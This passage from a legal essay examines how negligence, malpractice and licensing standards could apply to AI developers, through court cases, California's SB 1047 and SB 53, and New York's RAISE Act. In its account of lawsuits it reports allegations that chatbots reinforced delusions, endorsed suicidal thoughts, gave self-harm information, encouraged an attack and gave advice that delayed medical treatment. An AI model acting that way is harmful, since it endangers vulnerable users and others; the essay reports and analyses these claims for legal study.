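Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, goes much further than Choi. In a 2025 article in the Washington University Law Review, she proposes that only licensed engineers be allowed to build commercial AI products. They would receive standardised training, follow mandatory technical and ethical guidelines, and be subject to discipline by tribunals of their peers. Choi hesitates to apply the professional standard to AI developers partly because their field is young and lacks agreed standards. Sharma replies that "those are the very reasons for professionalization", which would force the field to mature.

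Her main example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some in four weeks, to diagnose patients and predict the spread of the virus. Researchers who later evaluated the tools found "basic errors" in training and testing, and concluded that none was ready for use on patients, although hospitals were already using them. A licence could have helped, because an engineer who might lose it has a reason to refuse a rushed job before anyone is hurt.

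But if the errors were basic, experts already agreed that they were errors, and a jury could have judged them under a reasonable care standard. Cases in which experts disagree are harder, because a licensing body would have to choose a practice without knowing whether it was right, and could punish engineers who had found a better one. Choi doesn't think professional status requires a licence, though he sees licensing as an effective way to keep unqualified people from building shoddy or malicious models.

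Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and agents, partly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose the chatbot with the $8 million safeguard would earn its company $4 million and be worth another $20 million to the public. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay $5 million in damages, so it would keep the chatbot off the market even though it does far more good than harm. Under negligence, the company could release it.

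He also thinks products liability is too narrow, since some of the danger arises before a company sells anything, for example when it stores a model's weights insecurely or uses a powerful model internally. Courts can apply negligence law to such conduct without first deciding whether there is a product.

Critics of negligence usually object that the plaintiff can't prove what the developers did wrong inside a system that nobody fully understands. To solve this, Ramakrishnan would borrow a malfunction doctrine from products liability. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. For instance, if a company's AI agent emptied a stranger's bank account, the stranger would not have to identify the flaw in its training.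 The company could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

This would help plaintiffs more than anything in Choi's scheme except strict liability. It also restores the focus on the system's behaviour that Choi wanted to abandon, but only at the start of the case, when the plaintiff knows least. Ramakrishnan doesn't think any liability rule is enough. He warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, as Crootof's example suggests it might. He calls for regulation that gives government bodies or neutral experts the power to check companies' investigations and disclosures.

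Musser accepts Choi's comparison with malpractice but argues that it implies a limit on who can sue. A professional who causes purely economic loss is normally liable only to clients and a small group of others the work was meant to benefit. Musser would likewise limit software developers' duties to people with whom they have a contract or a relationship close to one (near-privity). In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused roughly $10 billion in losses, which extended far beyond its own customers. If everyone affected could sue, one mistake could destroy almost any software company.

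The limit makes sense for financial losses but would be hard to defend for injuries, where tort law already imposes a general duty of care towards strangers. If a chatbot helped a user attack someone, the victim would have no contract with the company. Musser's version of the malpractice standard is also looser than Choi's. It treats professional custom as a presumption that a jury can override in exceptional circumstances, so it falls between customary care and reasonable care.

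### What courts have decided

Most of the recent injury suits combine negligence with products liability. The leading early ruling came in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become obsessed with a chatbot. Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in central Florida, found that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that constitutional free speech protections barred the suit, according to Claims Journal (2025). She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the other claims continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

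According to AI Standard of Care's *Companion Chatbots*, an unsigned online guide, Conway also treated the Character.AI app as a product, but only for alleged defects in its design, not for the ideas its chatbots expressed. This partly answers Choi's doubt about whether AI can be a product. But the ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and other courts don't have to follow it.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Coordination makes the cases easier to manage but does not determine fault. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs,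 announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

*Doe v. OpenAI* shows how negligence and products liability overlap (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The plaintiff says that a ChatGPT user was generating false clinical-style reports about her and sending them to her family and colleagues, and that OpenAI did nothing after she identified him and asked for help. She calls the chatbot's design defective and accuses OpenAI of failing to take reasonable care because it "prioritized engagement over safety". Her complaint about the design fits either theory, but her complaint that OpenAI ignored a warning fits negligence much better, which supports Choi's preference for judging conduct.

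In May 2025 a Georgia judge ended a radio host's defamation suit against OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, finding that the company was not negligent, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The argument has a basis in ordinary negligence law, which generally imposes no duty to prevent other people's crimes unless the defendant had a special relationship with someone involved or made the danger worse. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT made the danger worse by encouraging the attack.

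No court appears to have accepted or rejected a professional malpractice claim against AI developers as of early December 2026. The closest claims accuse OpenAI of practising another profession. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI for the unlicensed practice of law, among other things, after a woman used ChatGPT to try to reopen a case she had settled. She filed 21 motions with its help, according to the complaint quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit and describes ChatGPT as "a helpful tool and research aid", according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*.

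Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, makes a similar claim about medicine. MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis* (2026) reports that he is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and the "unauthorized practice of medicine", alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. His case has joined the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* notes that he also relies on negligence per se, which treats breaking a safety statute as proof of unreasonable conduct.

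Even if these plaintiffs win, they won't establish the kind of malpractice Choi has in mind. They compare ChatGPT's advice with the work of a lawyer or a doctor and do not rely on the customs of AI developers. A court could decide that ChatGPT had practised medicine without deciding whether the people who trained it belong to a profession.

### The American Law Institute's project

Courts may eventually get guidance from the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project begun in October 2024. Its reporters, who draft the text, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ramakrishnan. Choi is one of the advisers, along with Sharkey, Sharma, Zipursky and lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The Institute chose to write principles instead of a restatement because there was too little case law to restate. In a podcast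 interview summarised in Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld describes the aim as working out "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require". The interview also covered whether AI systems are products or services.

According to The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's project covers only bodily injury and property damage. It therefore excludes pure economic loss, where professional status would make the most obvious difference to a plaintiff. Choi's question about the standard of care still matters, because the choice between customary and reasonable care also affects injury cases. The drafting is at an early stage, and the institute scheduled a meeting of advisers and members on a preliminary draft for October 30, 2026.

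## What "reasonable care" meant in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies building the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Choi discussed it in his Lawfare essay, published three days before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his article never mentions it. Choi wants the law to examine the people who build AI systems, and he called the bill a "step in that direction" because it imposed a duty to take reasonable care. He did not discuss whether a court applying the bill would have deferred to the industry's customs.

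### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million. The duties fell on the "developer", which at these prices meant a company rather than the individuals Choi writes about. SB 1047 based oversight on the amount of computing power, an approach Choi criticises in the EU's AI Act.

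The bill dealt only with "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

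The deaths and delusions alleged in the current suits against OpenAI would have fallen outside this definition.

Before training a covered model, a company would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the company's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. It also had to describe the tests for that risk, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed the protocol. Before release, the company had to test the model and take reasonable care to add safeguards, and it could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

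The Attorney General could sue for damages and for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The bill also voided contract terms that waived liability for violations, much as malpractice law stops professionals from having clients sign away their claims.

The final text of SB 1047 limited civil penalties for unsafe development to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but it set no such condition for injunctions. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) leaves out this exception when it says the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. By allowing injunctions without harm, the bill went further than negligence law, which requires an actual injury. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket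 but is not liable for negligence.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Until August 2024, the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. Critics said companies would have to prove their models safe in every possible use. Brookings replies that, under the bill's express terms, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

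Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, changed the wording anyway. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change reflected the fact that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. He also noted that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law. Brookings expected the change to reduce safety rigour but increase legal certainty.

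Reasonable assurance and reasonable care differ most when tests are inconclusive. If a company ran every available test and still couldn't tell whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, it would have trouble giving reasonable assurance. Under reasonable care, it could argue that it did everything a prudent company would do, although a jury might think a prudent company would have delayed the release. METR's difficulty in setting an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities suggests that such cases would have been common.

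A week after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It listed "clarifying the standard of care" as one benefit. As Anthropic read the bill, a company could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of its models, and its liability would depend partly on the quality of its protocol, which would give companies a reason to write protocols that worked. Anthropic already had such a policy and stood to gain from a rule that rewarded it, but so did Google and OpenAI, which opposed the bill.

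Anthropic still worried that auditors would have to check compliance with a standard as ambiguous as "reasonable care", and that the Attorney General could seek injunctions before any harm occurred. It wrote that methods of reducing risk often looked more like research problems than established best practices. It thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Cotra's 2026 account suggests the field was still not ready for them.

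Google, Meta and OpenAI feared that the bill would hamper innovation, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Andrews' *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that OpenAI also wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to regulate AI safety. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which support openly released models, complained that the bill's definitions were vague and that its computing thresholds would soon be obsolete. They had some reason to worry about open models. Brookings notes that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might well have found it careless to release a dangerous one. But a jury could reach the same conclusion under existing negligence law.

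### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to its scope. By covering only the largest and most expensive models, he wrote, it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

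Newsom's point about high-risk settings is a better objection to the bill's fixed requirements, such as the annual audit, than to its duty of care, because what counts as reasonable care already depends on the circumstances. Senator Wiener replied in a statement that the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from US policymakers, and that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

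### Whose view of care would have counted

The final bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol
2. how faithfully it had followed the protocol
3. whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with comparably powerful models
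4. the quality and rigour of its work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks of critical harm

The third consideration made industry custom relevant but "not conclusive." This is the ordinary reasonable care standard, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, not the customary care standard that courts apply to doctors. A company could not have defended itself simply by matching its competitors, nor would it automatically have lost if its protocol was worse than theirs.

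The fourth consideration partly addresses Crootof's concern that a company's record of known risks will be used against it in court. Under SB 1047, thorough documentation would also have helped the company, and failing to investigate would have counted against it.

Custom mattered more in the first version of the bill than in the final one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text, explains that companies had to implement "covered guidance", which included the safety practices of companies with comparable models. Custom was therefore a mandatory minimum, although following it did not make an unreasonable risk acceptable. The final version required companies only to "consider" industry best practices and official guidance.

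Under the March version, a new state agency would also have proposed model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a dangerous model. That would have given the state some influence over how jurors understood care in those cases. The August amendments dropped the agency and moved its three main tasks elsewhere, but drafting jury instructions was not one of them.

Only a handful of companies could afford to train covered models, so a few weak protocols might have been enough to make weak protocols look normal. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who supported the bill, wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", and a standard based on customary care would have come close to letting them do so.

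### Reasonable care without the bill

Choi pointed out that courts "don't need to wait for legislation" to hear negligence claims against AI developers. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill, and Brookings argues that the bill largely clarified this duty. Ordinary negligence law has no computing threshold, so it also covers the smaller models that worried Newsom.

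The bill would have helped the Attorney General most in cases where someone else used a developer's model to do harm. SB 1047 expressly required developers to take care to avoid enabling critical harm, so the Attorney General would not have had to argue for an exception to the usual rule that a defendant is not liable for other people's crimes. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated malicious hijacking as foreseeable. He thinks a company has a better defence if outsiders have retrained its model and it now behaves very differently.

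Violating a specific rule in a statute can itself prove fault, under a doctrine called negligence per se. The doctrine doesn't help when a statute only requires "reasonable care", because the court still has to decide what was reasonable. More detailed standards could fill that gap. Choi thinks breaking a useful standard could help prove carelessness, while following one would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care.

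Choi did not think the best-known standard was useful enough. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists broad principles such as safety, fairness and privacy, but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". It also cites a lack of consensus on reliable ways to measure risk. Choi concludes that experts disagree about how to measure risk as well as how much of it to accept. SB 1047 required companies to consider applicable NIST guidance, but this framework does not specify how much testing is enough.

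Choi still hopes for consensus standards, partly because commercial AI systems use similar methods, but developers can agree on how to train a model without agreeing on how to make it safe.

### The laws that followed

Newsom signed a narrower bill a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The Legislature wrote in the law's findings that safety will depend partly on companies "taking due care", but no operative section imposes a general duty of reasonable care.

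*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a July draft, notes that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans. The final law also lets each company largely set its own standard. A company can comply by following a weak framework of its own, but it risks a penalty whenever it falls short of a demanding one.

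New York made a similar change. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and in March 2026 she signed amendments modelled on California's law. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), omits the ban and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

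| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty of reasonable care | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to follow the company's own plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both newer laws leave companies' other legal duties in place, so a company that complies with them can still be liable for negligence.

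### Published frameworks and internal standards as evidence

The frameworks could help prove industry custom. An AI expert can read what every large company has published, whereas a medical expert has to estimate how common a practice is. However, custom depends on what companies do, and a framework contains only what they promise to do. Companies must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they can redact trade secrets. And when California's legislators called frameworks "an industry best practice", they meant having and publishing one, not any particular safeguard.

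It is also unclear whose custom the frameworks record, because a corporate policy may reflect cost and competition as much as what the company's engineers consider safe.

Frameworks are more useful as evidence of reasonable care. A plaintiff could use a company's framework to show that the company had foreseen a danger, and a competitor's framework to show that a precaution was practical. This gives companies another reason to promise little. SB 1047 would have partly offset that incentive by letting a company benefit from a better protocol than its competitors had.

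More evidence may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on September 29, 2026. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord continues a policy of self-regulation and relies on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Each company has agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

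A voluntary standard can still matter in a negligence case. A company that fell below its own minimum would struggle to explain why that was reasonable. Meeting the minimum would show only that the company did the least it considered acceptable. Choi notes that the law sometimes recognises duties a defendant has assumed, so a plaintiff might also argue that the company took on a duty by making the pledge. That would be harder to establish, because the companies made their promises to the government rather than to the people their models might injure.

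If the six companies' standards are similar, they will be some evidence of the agreement Choi wants before jurors apply reasonable care, though the companies may agree only on cheap controls. If the standards differ, a court applying customary care would have to decide whether one company's internal rule can count as a respectable minority practice. Under reasonable care, a jury could compare the six standards and ask why the defendant chose a weaker one.
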